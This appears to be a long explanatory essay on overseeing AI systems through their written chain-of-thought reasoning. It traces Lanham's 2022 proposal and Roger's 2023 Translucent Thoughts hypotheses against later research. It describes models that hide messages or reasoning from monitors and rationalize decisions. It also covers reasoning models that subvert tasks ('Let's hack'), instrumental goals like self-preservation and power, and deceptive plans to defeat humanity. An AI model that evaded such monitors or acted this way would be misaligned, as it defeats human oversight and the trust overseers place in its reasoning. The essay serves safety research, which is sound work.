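# Overseeing AI systems through their written reasoning: the conditions proposed in 2022–2023 and how they have held up

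## How a language model reasons in text, and why one might oversee it there

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In 2022 and 2023, Tamera Lanham and Fabien Roger, researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), each proposed overseeing models by reading this text. A human or automated reader would check it for plans and motives that the answer does not show, and could then block the answer or call for a closer look. Whether this can work depends on how the text relates to the computation that produces the answer, which in turn depends on how a language model runs.

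### Tokens, layers and serial steps

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from the one below it and the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. A sampling procedure then picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The network runs again on the longer text, so generating 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes.

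Many computations run in parallel within a forward pass, but the number of layers limits how many serial steps fit into it. Serial steps are computations that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. A longer prompt does not raise the limit, since it adds parallel computation but no layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, traced the routes that information can take through a transformer. Later tokens can use the result of a high layer only in still higher layers. Information can return to the lowest layers only through the token that the model has just written.

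Writing therefore lets a model compute in more sequential steps. If a network has L layers, an immediate answer can use a chain of at most L layers. If the model first writes n tokens of reasoning, the longest chain grows to (n + 1) × L. With 100 layers and 50 tokens of reasoning, that is 5,100 layers instead of 100. But this longer chain has to pass through the written tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the choice of each one can carry at most about 16 bits of information, and Roger based his case for oversight on this limit.

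Adding 29 and 57 shows the effect on a small scale. The answer is 86, and a model writes it from left to right, so the 8 comes first. But the 8 depends on the carry from the right-hand column. A model that answers at once by the school method has to add 9 and 7, keep the carry and add the left-hand column, all in the pass that produces the first digit. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models on this kind of sum with the steps written out. One line of working records a 6 and a carry of 1, the next adds 2, 5 and the carried 1, and the answer follows. When the model reaches the second column, the carry is already in the text, so it can use all its layers for the remaining work.

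Adding two columns of digits is not hard for a large network, but adding eight may be, because a carry can run through all of them. Nye and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on sums of one to eight digits. Above a certain size, models that wrote out their working learned to add, while those that didn't failed even at the largest size. On sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the models without working failed completely, and those with it did better the larger they were. But a model has to learn how to use written working. When the same team had only 374 programming tasks to train on, a model that predicted a program's result directly got 10% right, and one that first wrote out the program's steps got 5%.

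### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Nye and colleagues trained models to write their working in a space they called a scratchpad. About two months later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models needed no such training. They could imitate a handful of worked examples in the prompt. In the paper's best-known problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Asked directly, the model answered 27. Given worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The benefit appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters, and it was largest on complicated problems. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to elicit a chain of thought without worked examples.

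Two control experiments by Wei and colleagues bear directly on oversight. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of its working, which gave it extra forward passes without any content. In the other, it wrote the working after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than no working at all. For those models, on those mathematical problems, the working helped because of its content and because it came before the answer. These results are averages over a benchmark, so they don't show whether any particular answer depended on the working above it.

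Until 2024, chain of thought was mostly a way of prompting. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) then introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and developers score each attempt and update the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Models trained this way to write out long reasoning before they answer or act are called reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for one in early 2025. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes the simplest version, R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a model that had only had its basic training and used fixed rules to reward it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the proper markers, without supplying any human examples of reasoning.

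### What training acts on

Several training signals shape a reasoning model's chain of thought, and each has different consequences for someone reading it. The first is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a vast body of mostly human writing. Korbak and colleagues attribute a strong "natural language prior" to pretraining, meaning that by default a model uses words in its reasoning much as people use them. The transformer design doesn't require this, and the tokens could in principle serve as a private code.

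The model is next rewarded for correct outcomes. A program checks the final answer and ignores how the model got there. The check can be as simple as the rule used in the evaluations of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which compares the answer in a marked box with the known value. Korbak and colleagues argue that under pure outcome reward, training shapes the written reasoning much as it shapes the numbers inside the network, only through its contribution to a right answer. This can help oversight, because the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent, and the text may therefore show intentions that training has taught it to keep out of its answers. But the reward also does nothing to keep the text readable.

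Developers can also reward the reasoning itself, a practice called process supervision. They may score each step for validity, or the whole for brevity, style or the absence of offensive content. In mathematics, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a grader trained on individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on final results. However, penalizing reasoning that looks bad may only make it look better, which could mislead someone reading it. In practice, developers combine different kinds of reward. R1, the successor to R1-Zero, also received a reward for language consistency, and in a later phase its developers added rewards for helpfulness and safety from a learned model of human preferences.

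### The case for reading the reasoning

A monitor is a person or, more often, another language model that reads what a model produces and flags problems. A monitor that sees only outputs cannot tell whether a good answer was given for bad reasons. Wei and colleagues found a harmless example when they checked the written reasoning behind 50 correct answers from one model. The reasoning was sound in 48 cases, but in the other two it was faulty and reached the right number by coincidence, which a check of the answers alone would have missed.

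A model that reaches a correct answer in arithmetic through faulty reasoning will probably get the next problem wrong. It is harder to notice that a model is right for the wrong reasons when it advises on a policy whose effects take years to appear, or behaves well because something in the prompt suggests a test. In these cases, the written reasoning may contain the only early sign of a problem. The sign is sometimes explicit. In its work on monitoring, OpenAI reported that reasoning models about to subvert a task often said so in their reasoning, in phrases like "Let's hack", and that a second language model could detect these passages.

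Korbak and colleagues favour such monitoring but note that a model can do some of its reasoning inside the forward passes and write only innocuous text. An incriminating passage is therefore good grounds for an investigation, but its absence is weak evidence of safety unless there is reason to think the misconduct needed more serial steps than the model could take without writing them down. OpenAI also attached conditions when it released o1, writing that the chain of thought lets it read the model's mind "assuming it is faithful and legible" (quoted in Willison, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*).

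### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning reflects the computation that led to the output. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of the model's behaviour, here from its reasoning, such as whether the model cheated on a test or whether a hint in the prompt swayed its answer. Unlike faithfulness, monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, so changing the monitor can raise or lower it even if the model stays the same.

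Experimenters can't look up what a network computed, so they test faithfulness and monitorability through the model's behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a different test for each. For faithfulness, a predictor sees a model's answer and written reasoning on one question, then guesses its answer to a slightly altered one. The score reflects how much better these guesses are than those of a predictor that doesn't see the reasoning. For monitorability, the experimenters add something to the input that changes the model's answer, and a monitor has to detect the influence from the reasoning alone. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it leaves alone, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

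A model's written reasoning can be connected to its answer and still be hard to judge, as a study of software vulnerabilities suggests. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a reasoning model analyse code for security flaws. They found a pattern of activity inside the network that accompanied the written step of identifying a flaw. Suppressing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns, so the written step seems to correspond to something that affects the answer. They then gave a jury of three language models the code, the written reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and asked whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury agreed with human experts 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have reached by always answering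 "correct".

In one of its errors, the jury accepted the model's false claim that null characters (the markers that end a string in the C language) could sit inside the text and make the program reserve too little memory. This can't happen, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. The jury already had everything it needed to see this, so longer or more honest written reasoning would not have helped it.

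The evidence that the reasoning was faithful is thin. The difference between 15 cases and the results for random patterns is right at the usual threshold of statistical significance, and Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown faithfulness. Their case does show that we cannot conclude that text is unfaithful just because a monitor failed. A monitor's success does not establish that the text is faithful either. In a second experiment, a monitor correctly identified whether a false appeal to authority had changed the model's answer in all 22 cases, but the final answers alone would have been enough to tell, so its success gives no information about the reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which report some results, obtain them by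 different methods.

### Precursors

Researchers wanted to supervise how a machine reaches an answer before chain-of-thought prompting existed. From 2018 the research organisation Ought worked on factored cognition, which divides a hard problem into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks readers to imagine having 15 minutes for a question and a hundred fast copies of themselves to delegate to, each of whom can also delegate. Every contribution is small enough to record, so a model can learn to imitate it. The idea came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's plan to build capable systems by repeating this kind of delegation, and later experiments on reasoning built from separate steps used it again.

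The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, came closer to the later proposals with its Visible Thoughts Project. In November 2021, MIRI (2021) offered $1.2 million in prizes and budgets for a collection of interactive adventure stories, each annotated with the narrator's thoughts at every turn. The thoughts were to "play an active role in constructing the output" rather than explain it afterwards. MIRI suggested checking this by changing the thoughts and seeing whether the story changed sensibly with them. According to the announcement, its author had little hope for alignment plans of this sort and wanted evidence on whether they could work at all. MIRI had shut the project down by the end of May 2024.

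In April 2022, a few months before Lanham's proposal, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022) distinguished outcome-based systems from process-based ones. An outcome-based system learns from final results, and a sufficiently capable one will eventually game the measure of those results. A process-based system is built from steps that people understand and supervise directly, so it can also be used where results arrive too late to learn from. Ought expected the two approaches to compete, because training a whole system on one overall score nearly always improves that score but makes the parts less meaningful. A model like R1-Zero is hard to classify because it writes out its steps in full, as a process-based system would, but its reward depends only on the final answer, apart from the rule about markers.

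## Lanham's 2022 proposal and its three requirements

Ought wanted to build systems out of steps that people supervise, while Lanham proposed overseeing the steps that language models already wrote when prompted. She published *Externalized reasoning oversight* on 3 August 2022, while developing the idea at SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. She used "externalized reasoning" to mean chain-of-thought prompting and similar techniques, which had just set records on several reasoning benchmarks, including 50.3% on MATH, a mathematics test.

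The oversight would look for reasoning that people disapprove of. Lanham was thinking mainly of convergent instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged or gaining power. These goals help with almost any other aim, so a model might arrive at them whatever its developers trained it to do. She was also thinking of deception and "non-myopic" reasoning, which plans for effects beyond the answer at hand. She expected overseeing reasoning to give stronger guarantees than overseeing outputs, but only if developers could do three things: assess whether a model's reasoning is authentic, create models whose reasoning is authentic, and oversee that reasoning. The order matters because a dangerous action can get past a filter on reasoning if that reasoning has no bearing on what the model does.

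### What authentic reasoning requires

Lanham admitted that her notion of authenticity was vague. She defined it by its purpose, as whatever people need in order to trust that reasoning they disapprove of could not go undetected. When Roger summarized her post in his own proposal, he divided authenticity into three requirements: the reasoning must be complete, straightforward and causally responsible for the output.

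Reasoning is complete if it includes every step that a human would consider important, even a step the model could take inside a single forward pass. It is straightforward if no crucial information in the text is hidden from a human reader. It is causally responsible if it produces the answer. In Roger's example of a failure, ChatGPT answers "A" and then explains why for four paragraphs, which is too late for the explanation to affect the answer.

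Suppose a company asks a model to choose between two suppliers, and the model writes a comparison of their prices and delivery times. The choice may have been fixed as soon as the model read the names, in which case the comparison had no effect on it. Or the comparison may have affected the choice, but so did a bias toward one supplier's country that the text never mentions. Or the order in which the model listed the prices may have served as a signal to its later forward passes. The text could be the same in all three cases, so a test for one of these failures doesn't rule out the others.

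A commenter from Ought gave nearly the same list but used "legible" instead of "straightforward". The two words differ slightly in meaning, since reasoning written in an invented shorthand is not legible even if it contains no hidden message.

Completeness is the hardest of these requirements to define, because nobody has a clear definition of a step. In the sum 29 + 57, carrying the one is a step for a schoolchild, but a large model may produce 86 in one pass without any separate carry. Requiring it to write the carry would add work and tell the reader little. Roger objected that, for many tasks, making the reasoning explicit is much harder than learning to do the task in one pass, so requiring strict completeness would severely limit what a system could do. Lanham also left open what it means for a model to be "actually using" its written reasoning.

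People can test causal responsibility by editing a model's written reasoning and seeing how the answer changes. Lanham had drafted some tests but considered them far from foolproof, even taken together. She kept them in a separate document, behind a link that readers had to correct by hand, because she didn't want web scrapers to add them to the training data of a language model, which might then learn to pass them. She suggested improving the tests with something like the builder–breaker method of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), in which one side proposes a solution and the other looks for a case where it fails.

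### Building models that depend on written reasoning

Good tests might show that no existing model reasons authentically, so developers would also need ways to build one that does. Lanham saw this as a further safeguard, since developers could rely less on imperfect tests if a model's design made authentic reasoning likely. She wanted the resulting models to be reasonably competitive with mainstream ones, so that they would be a real alternative. In an interview after she joined Anthropic, she was more worried that other techniques would displace written reasoning, but still thought a few people should bet on its survival. So far that bet has proved right, as reasoning models have made written reasoning standard.

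Lanham's most direct idea was to give the model fewer parameters, possibly by removing layers. A shallower network has to write down more of its serial steps. With half the layers, it needs about twice as many tokens to perform the same number of steps. Lanham also hoped that a shallower model would be less able to anticipate the tests and evade them. However, removing layers reduces performance, and she acknowledged that the approach would not be competitive on its own if the written steps did not make up for the loss.

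*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a way to estimate how much hidden reasoning a smaller model would rule out. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can run without passing through a point that people can interpret, such as a written token. The paper measures this length in simple operations with at most two inputs. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because the additions can run in pairs at the same time.

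For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound on steps in a forward pass is 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. Cutting the parameters by a factor of 27 lowers the bound by a factor of only 2.6. The models may use far fewer steps than these bounds allow, so the real difference between them could be larger or smaller. But on these figures, a developer who relied only on shrinking the model would give up most of its capacity and still leave more than a third of the possible hidden depth.

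*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* describes another problem, which is the amount of computation training requires. Reinforcement learning scales far worse than pretraining, so bringing a small model up to the level of a large one through long written reasoning takes much more computation than training the large one. The article tentatively suggests that this is because a forward pass does some things more efficiently than text does. For example, writing out steps does little to help a model recall a fact, but it still uses tokens. Developers also often limit the length of reasoning during training, which works against making a model write everything out.

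The same team's alternative is to vary the depth from token to token. After every fifth layer, a small added component gives a probability of stopping. If the model stops, the remaining layers leave its internal numbers unchanged, and the model uses them to choose the next token. This is meant to remove spare computation. When the next token is easy to predict, as with "talk" in "walkie-talkie", an ordinary transformer can use its remaining layers to prepare for tokens several positions ahead, without any of that preparation appearing in the text.

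Training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate the full-depth original and to stop where an intermediate layer's prediction is already close to the final one. Reinforcement learning then pushes it to stop earlier, using the reward

R = R_task − λ × (average exit layer) − β × D_KL

Here R_task is the reward for doing the task, and D_KL measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's. A larger λ pushes the model harder to stop early, and a larger β keeps it closer to the original.

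So far the savings are small. After the first stage alone, the team tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 50 school mathematics problems and had GPT-5 grade the coherence of its reasoning out of 10. The unmodified model scored 8.9. The most aggressive setting saved 22.4% of the layers, but coherence fell to 1.1. The setting the team adopted saved 6.4% and scored 7.5.

Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026) then reported the reinforcement learning stage in *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning*. They used a model with 4 billion parameters and a set of questions about what people in a story know and believe. The average share of layers in use fell from 98% to about 95%, and accuracy rose from 47% to between 55% and 60%, measured on 60 questions. For the most part, the model had learned to skip its last layer.

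Pavlova and colleagues did not test whether the reasoning became more faithful. At 95% of its usual depth, a model can still do almost everything in one pass that it could do before. The reward also penalizes only the average depth, so the model can still use every layer on any hard token and could work out a hidden plan there. The team itself named another risk, that a model could reach its decision in its early layers and then write filler that looks like reasoning.

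Lanham's other idea was to train the model against an adversary, a second network that examines the model's internal states while it is still writing its reasoning and tries to predict the final answer. This adapts a published method for removing chosen information from a network's internal states. Developers train the adversary to predict the answer, and train the model to answer correctly while making the adversary fail. If the model had already determined its answer, the adversary would tend to succeed, so training should push the model to leave the answer undetermined until it has written out the reasoning that leads to it.

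Such an adversary would often find something. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal states, and found that a model can encode its final answer well before its written reasoning reveals it. On MMLU-Redux, a test of mostly exam-style knowledge questions, the reasoning could be cut short based on the probes' confidence with little loss of accuracy. On tasks where the answer emerges step by step, the text may follow the model's changing beliefs more closely. The adversary's test would then be hardest to pass on questions that the model can answer without any working. To pass, the model would have to avoid recalling something it knows until it had written a few lines about it, which could reduce accuracy and would not improve safety.

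Lanham called the idea far from a complete solution and mentioned concerns about the training distribution. A model that leaves its answer undecided on training questions may not do so on others. It could also avoid the penalty by storing the answer in a form that this adversary can't decode. The penalty also needs to allow for cases where the adversary should succeed. In the cafeteria problem, once the model has written "3 + 6", the answer will clearly be 9, so a blanket penalty would punish the model for following its own reasoning. Developers would need to penalize only what the adversary can tell beyond what the text already implies.

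The commenter from Ought preferred factored cognition, which splits the reasoning across separate model calls that don't share the whole context, as a way to enforce completeness and causal responsibility. Ought was already building tools to inspect such divided reasoning, using questions such as whether the experiment in a paper used a placebo. One call might pick out the passages about the control group, and a second might answer from those passages alone, without access to anything the first didn't write down.

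This also makes hidden messages harder to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points out that a model would have to place each coded message in exactly the part of the text that goes to the call that needs it, while keeping the visible reasoning coherent. However, the model still doesn't have to write down what it does within each call's forward passes.

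*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's training but not its architecture. It trains directly for monitorability and concentrates on the least informative examples. The method substantially restored monitorability where other training had degraded it, and in other models it improved predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. This goal is less demanding than Lanham's, because reasoning can help a monitor predict what a model will do and still omit steps she would want to see. *A Concrete Roadmap* warns that training against monitors can lead models to encode their reasoning.

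### Overseeing the reasoning

Lanham suggested two ways to use a model with authentic reasoning. In deployment, automated tools could scan the reasoning for deception, instrumental goals and non-myopic planning before the system acted on its output, and stop the action and raise an alarm if they found any. She thought these tools could be simpler than the model they oversee, which would help because an overseer as capable as the model would raise the same worries.

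Developers could also fine-tune the model on human approval of its reasoning, though Lanham warned that this might teach it to obscure its reasoning or hide messages in it. A filter avoids that pressure as long as nobody trains the model on the filter's outputs. But a filter can only block a badly motivated model, not change its motives, so the model will produce the same kind of reasoning on the next task.

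### Catastrophe as a side effect

In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that a model might cause a catastrophe without ever thinking about harming anyone. He guessed that when people drive other species to extinction, more than 99% of cases happen because they change the species' environment for some other purpose, for instance by using the pesticide DDT or cutting down forests. An AI system that was designing a fusion generator, or making huge numbers of self-copying machines, could similarly destroy the conditions that people need. Its reasoning would be about engineering, so the overseer would have to work out independently that a very complicated plan would kill people.

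Developers could tell the model to consider whether its plans will kill lots of humans. Wentworth thought this would address only one danger, leaving countless others that nobody would think to ask about.

Lanham answered that she was trying to address only reasoning that people would disapprove of, and that this kind of failure does not depend on such reasoning. She wrote that AI could still fail in many other ways even if her research direction were wildly successful. Another reply suggested that many different models, some smaller and all reasoning in text, could search for harmful side effects and questions that people had missed. The response was that asking an AI which questions to ask is much like asking it what to do, and works only if its alignment is already solved.

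Wentworth's objection limits the scope of the proposal but does not defeat it. Oversight of reasoning was meant to catch bad intentions, and it could still do that if other methods handled side effects. Authentic reasoning would also let people read the system's plan, although they would still have to foresee its consequences. The objection matters less when harm builds up slowly and visibly, because people would then try to stop the system. To carry on, the system would probably have to reason about how to get around them, and Lanham's overseer should notice that. The overseer would get no such warning if the harm came too fast for anyone to object or if nobody recognized it in time.

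### The comparison with eliciting latent knowledge

Another commenter doubted that assessing authenticity was easier than the problem it was supposed to help solve. A general way to tell whether a model's text faithfully shows all its internal thinking would be a huge advance in interpretability, the study of what networks compute. It might even solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which ARC had described in a report the year before.

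In ARC's main example, an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief tampers with the camera so the diamond still seems to be there. The system may know that the diamond is gone. Developers want to train it to report what it knows, but people grade its reports by what they see on the screen. A system that reports what a human would believe gets the same grades as an honest one when people judge correctly, and better grades when the camera fools them.

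It is similarly hard to judge whether written reasoning is complete. The text can be sensible and coherent but omit the consideration that decided the answer, and a human grader cannot see the omission. If a test could confirm that the reasoning was complete for any model and any question, developers could use it to select models that write down whatever influences their answers, including knowledge that people lack. The commenter was therefore right that the fully general version of Lanham's first condition is about as hard as the general problem.

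One advantage of Lanham's approach is that experimenters can test causal responsibility directly, by changing the written reasoning and running the model again, without understanding the network's internal numbers. This helps much less with completeness, because they don't know what is missing and so can't simply edit it.

If authenticity has to guarantee that no disapproved reasoning escapes notice, this objection would defeat the proposal until someone makes a major advance in interpretability. Lanham herself listed among the proposal's shortcomings that authenticity might be impossible to assess or achieve. But Korbak and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be a valuable additional layer of safety even if it doesn't completely represent the actual reasoning. On that view, a partial test is worth having, provided people don't treat a clean result as proof.

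### Rationalization

The commenter also objected that people often think in words, but even in private they make up acceptable reasons for decisions they have already made on other grounds. The commenter asked what would stop a language model from doing the same.

Lanham replied that good tests should detect reasoning that does not cause the conclusion, and that two of her tests made a start on this. She added that system design could also help. DeepMind's selection-inference method alternates between choosing relevant facts and drawing a conclusion from them, and divides the work among several context windows (the stretches of text a model can see at one time). She thought this might make long chains of motivated reasoning less likely.

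Later research supports the commenter's suspicion. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) draws on earlier studies to conclude that written reasoning often diverges from the hidden computations behind a model's predictions. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which Lanham led, found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and not at all for others. That finding also supports part of her reply, because experimenters could tell these tasks apart by altering the text, which nobody can do with a person's private thoughts.

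But a test of causal responsibility can miss one kind of rationalization. Suppose something in the prompt biases the model towards supplier B, and the model writes a one-sided case for B before choosing. If an experimenter rewrites the case to favour supplier A, the model may well choose A. The reasoning then passes the test because it caused the choice, even though it never mentions what made the case one-sided. Splitting the work across several calls would not help if the call that selects the facts has the same bias.

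The proposal could fail if models routinely left the most important influences out of their written reasoning on tasks that need oversight. Experimenters can look for such omissions by planting influences in the prompt, as they do when measuring monitorability.

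## Roger's translucent thoughts hypotheses

Lanham's plan needs a test for whether written reasoning omits anything important, and nobody has one. In 2023, Roger argued that developers might not need one. A model can run only a limited number of serial steps before it has to write a token. If the most dangerous plans take more steps than that, a model can't form one without writing part of it down, even if it leaves out much of its reasoning on easier tasks.

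The argument rests on three hypotheses about the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Roger meant the first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks. The hypotheses are that these systems will have language models at their core, will be unable to find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass, and will solve complex tasks by writing English. Roger called these the Translucent Thoughts hypotheses and put the probability that all three are true at around 20%, assuming AGI arrives before 2030. Each hypothesis could still be more likely than not, since three independent hypotheses at 58% each would have a joint probability of about 20%.

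### Thinking in plain sight

Roger had worked out the core idea in an earlier essay, "By Default, GPTs Think in Plain Sight". It starts from psychologists' division of human thought into System 1, fast intuition, and System 2, slow conscious reasoning. In the model of the brain that Roger adopted, conscious thinking is a short, repeated cycle in which intuition produces a thought and the brain broadcasts it to all its parts, where it shapes the next thought. Similarly, when a language model writes, each forward pass produces a token that every later pass can use as input.

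Roger's evidence came from the kind of task on which chain of thought helped. People need conscious reasoning for quantitative problems, and chain of thought greatly improved the results of Google's Minerva model on such problems. According to Roger, the best human translators work by intuition, and he knew of nobody who had used chain of thought to improve a model's translations.

Roger firmly classed deception as a System 2 task. An adult can easily deceive five-year-olds, but would find it extremely hard if the children could read the adult's every thought from the beginning, because they would notice the first idea about escaping their supervision.

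The essay made this claim only for models trained purely to predict human text. Roger thought such a model would need more serial steps than one pass allows to find both a reason to hide its thoughts and a way to do it. He expected training on human ratings to remove this protection. His plan was to have the first human-level models do alignment research while people read their reasoning. If a model occasionally thought about murder or concealment, the overseers would restart that run. If it often had such thoughts, they would shut the system down and would then have strong evidence to persuade governments to stop others from building AGI.

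### What each hypothesis claims

The claim about language models concerns the part of the system that generates and evaluates plans. Roger allowed that an AGI might also use a vision network, or a search procedure like the one in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. But vision networks are bad at devising deceptive plans, and search procedures could not generate and evaluate plans in the real world. He thought text was the only medium from which networks could learn to reason without excessive resources. So he expected even an all-purpose network such as DeepMind's Gato to do its most advanced planning by generating language, or to lose out to systems that did. He also gave reasons for doubt. Language models had not looked promising five years earlier, and another technology might overtake them just as fast. With enough computation, reinforcement learning might also produce agents that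 plan without generating any text.

The claim about a single forward pass has more parts:

- The models will be close relatives of the transformer. Transformers train efficiently because they compute a layer for all positions in the text at once, and this limits the serial steps in a pass to roughly the number of layers.
- They will have fewer than 2,000 layers, because deeper ones will be too expensive to train before 2030.
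- An effective plan to defeat humanity takes more than 2,000 serial steps to find.
- Training will not give the model a heuristic, a learned habit of response, that has the same effect as following such a plan.

Roger thought any of these could fail. A design with more internal steps might become dominant, or someone might find a way to add far more layers. A few thousand steps might be enough for a network if gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in training) has made it more efficient than a human brain. And an AI radically better than people at hacking might need no advance planning, because it could take over by following heuristics as basic as those that GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, uses to write a story about an AI takeover.

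The claim about English rests on models learning most of their knowledge from human text, which makes human language the easiest way for them to use it. Roger also argued that models that write tokens would remain competitive with designs that pass much richer internal signals from step to step. Choosing one token removes noise and commits the model to a single line of reasoning. A network with a richer channel would have to develop new circuits to use it, and it would get very little reward while developing them because they help only over thousands of steps. He again saw reinforcement learning as the main threat, because enough of it might lead a model to develop a more powerful language than English.

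### The 2,000-layer ceiling

Roger extrapolated the ceiling from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. The Chinchilla paper gives the best size of network for a given amount of training computation. For the amount, he took a figure from a well-known set of forecasts that use biology to estimate how much computation AGI will need. It starts from the information in the human genome and comes to about 10³³ operations, roughly a billion times what a network of Chinchilla's size requires. The best network for that budget would have 3,000 trillion parameters. In existing families of models, the number of layers grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.3, which gives

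80 × (3,000 trillion ÷ 70 billion)^0.3 ≈ 1,960 layers

The result is sensitive to the exponent. Roger found an exponent of 0.249 among GPT-3 models, and with 0.25 the formula gives about 1,150 layers. He called the estimate highly speculative because networks of quite different depths can perform about equally well.

Newer data support the low end. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) measured the depth of models with published parameters. Depth scaled as the 0.26 power of the number of parameters used per token. They calculate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

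To compare these measurements with Roger's ceiling, we have to convert units. Sheffield and colleagues count operations on two numbers, as the earlier work from Google DeepMind does, and they give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers for each token, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. With lists of 16,384 numbers and a text of a million tokens, each layer adds 93 operations, so Roger's 2,000 layers would be about 186,000 operations deep. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 operations, or about 180 such layers, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. If depth grows by a factor of 1.22 a year, going from 17,000 to 186,000 takes about 12 years. Ordinary transformers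 therefore seem likely to stay below the ceiling until well after 2030.

The claim that a plan needs more than 2,000 steps has much weaker support. Roger wrote that 2,000 steps didn't feel like enough, and compared models with people. A neuron takes about 1 millisecond to fire, and a person needs minutes to come up with a complex deceptive plan. Even 100 seconds allows 100,000 firings in sequence, which is 50 times the 2,000-step ceiling.

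This treats one layer of a network as equivalent to one firing of a neuron, which isn't obviously right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that people disagree about what counts as a layer. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers by the usual count, 1,954 steps in the calculation by Sheffield and colleagues, and 4,490 in the looser bound from Google DeepMind. A neuron also does more than one operation when it fires. If it adds up 8,000 inputs, that takes 13 rounds of adding in pairs. Counted this way, the person's plan takes about 1.3 million steps and the 2,000-layer network takes 186,000, so the factor of 50 shrinks to 7. This calculation is crude, but a factor of 7 leaves little margin if networks plan more efficiently than brains, a possibility Roger raised. For models of today's depth, the factor is still over 70.

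Complexity theory gives some independent support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. But this result describes how the required depth grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't establish whether one particular plan takes 500 steps or 50,000.

An 80-layer model gets 80 serial steps from one pass, but writing 4,000 tokens gives it up to 80 × 4,000 = 320,000. Roger regarded this as an overestimate, because most tokens contain no useful intermediate result. If one token in ten helps, the figure is 32,000, still 400 times the number from one pass. At that rate, the model would have to write about 12,500 tokens to match the human planner's 100,000 steps, and an overseer could read all of them.

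### Transparent and translucent text

Roger used "English" to mean any language with a large body of human text. He called thoughts transparent if the text holds exactly what a person would extract from it, and translucent if people can read at least part of the text, though it may hold more. Suppose a model that is planning a server migration writes "copy the backups first". If the text is transparent, this is only an instruction about backups, but if it is translucent, the choice of "first" over "initially" might also carry information to the model's later passes. Text that is mostly opaque doesn't count as translucent, even if a reader can make out a few phrases, though Roger admitted that the boundary is fuzzy.

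The earlier essay argued that models trained only on human text would have transparent thoughts, but the three hypotheses predict only translucent ones. Roger stated explicitly that systems with translucent thoughts are not safe by default.

A model may have low depth, as Sheffield and colleagues measure it, and still write reasoning that nobody can follow. They treat a written token as readable if the model learned its meaning from human material and developers have not since added new kinds of output or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for something else. They keep to this rule even when reinforcement learning has garbled the text, because they want a measure that developers can calculate before training.

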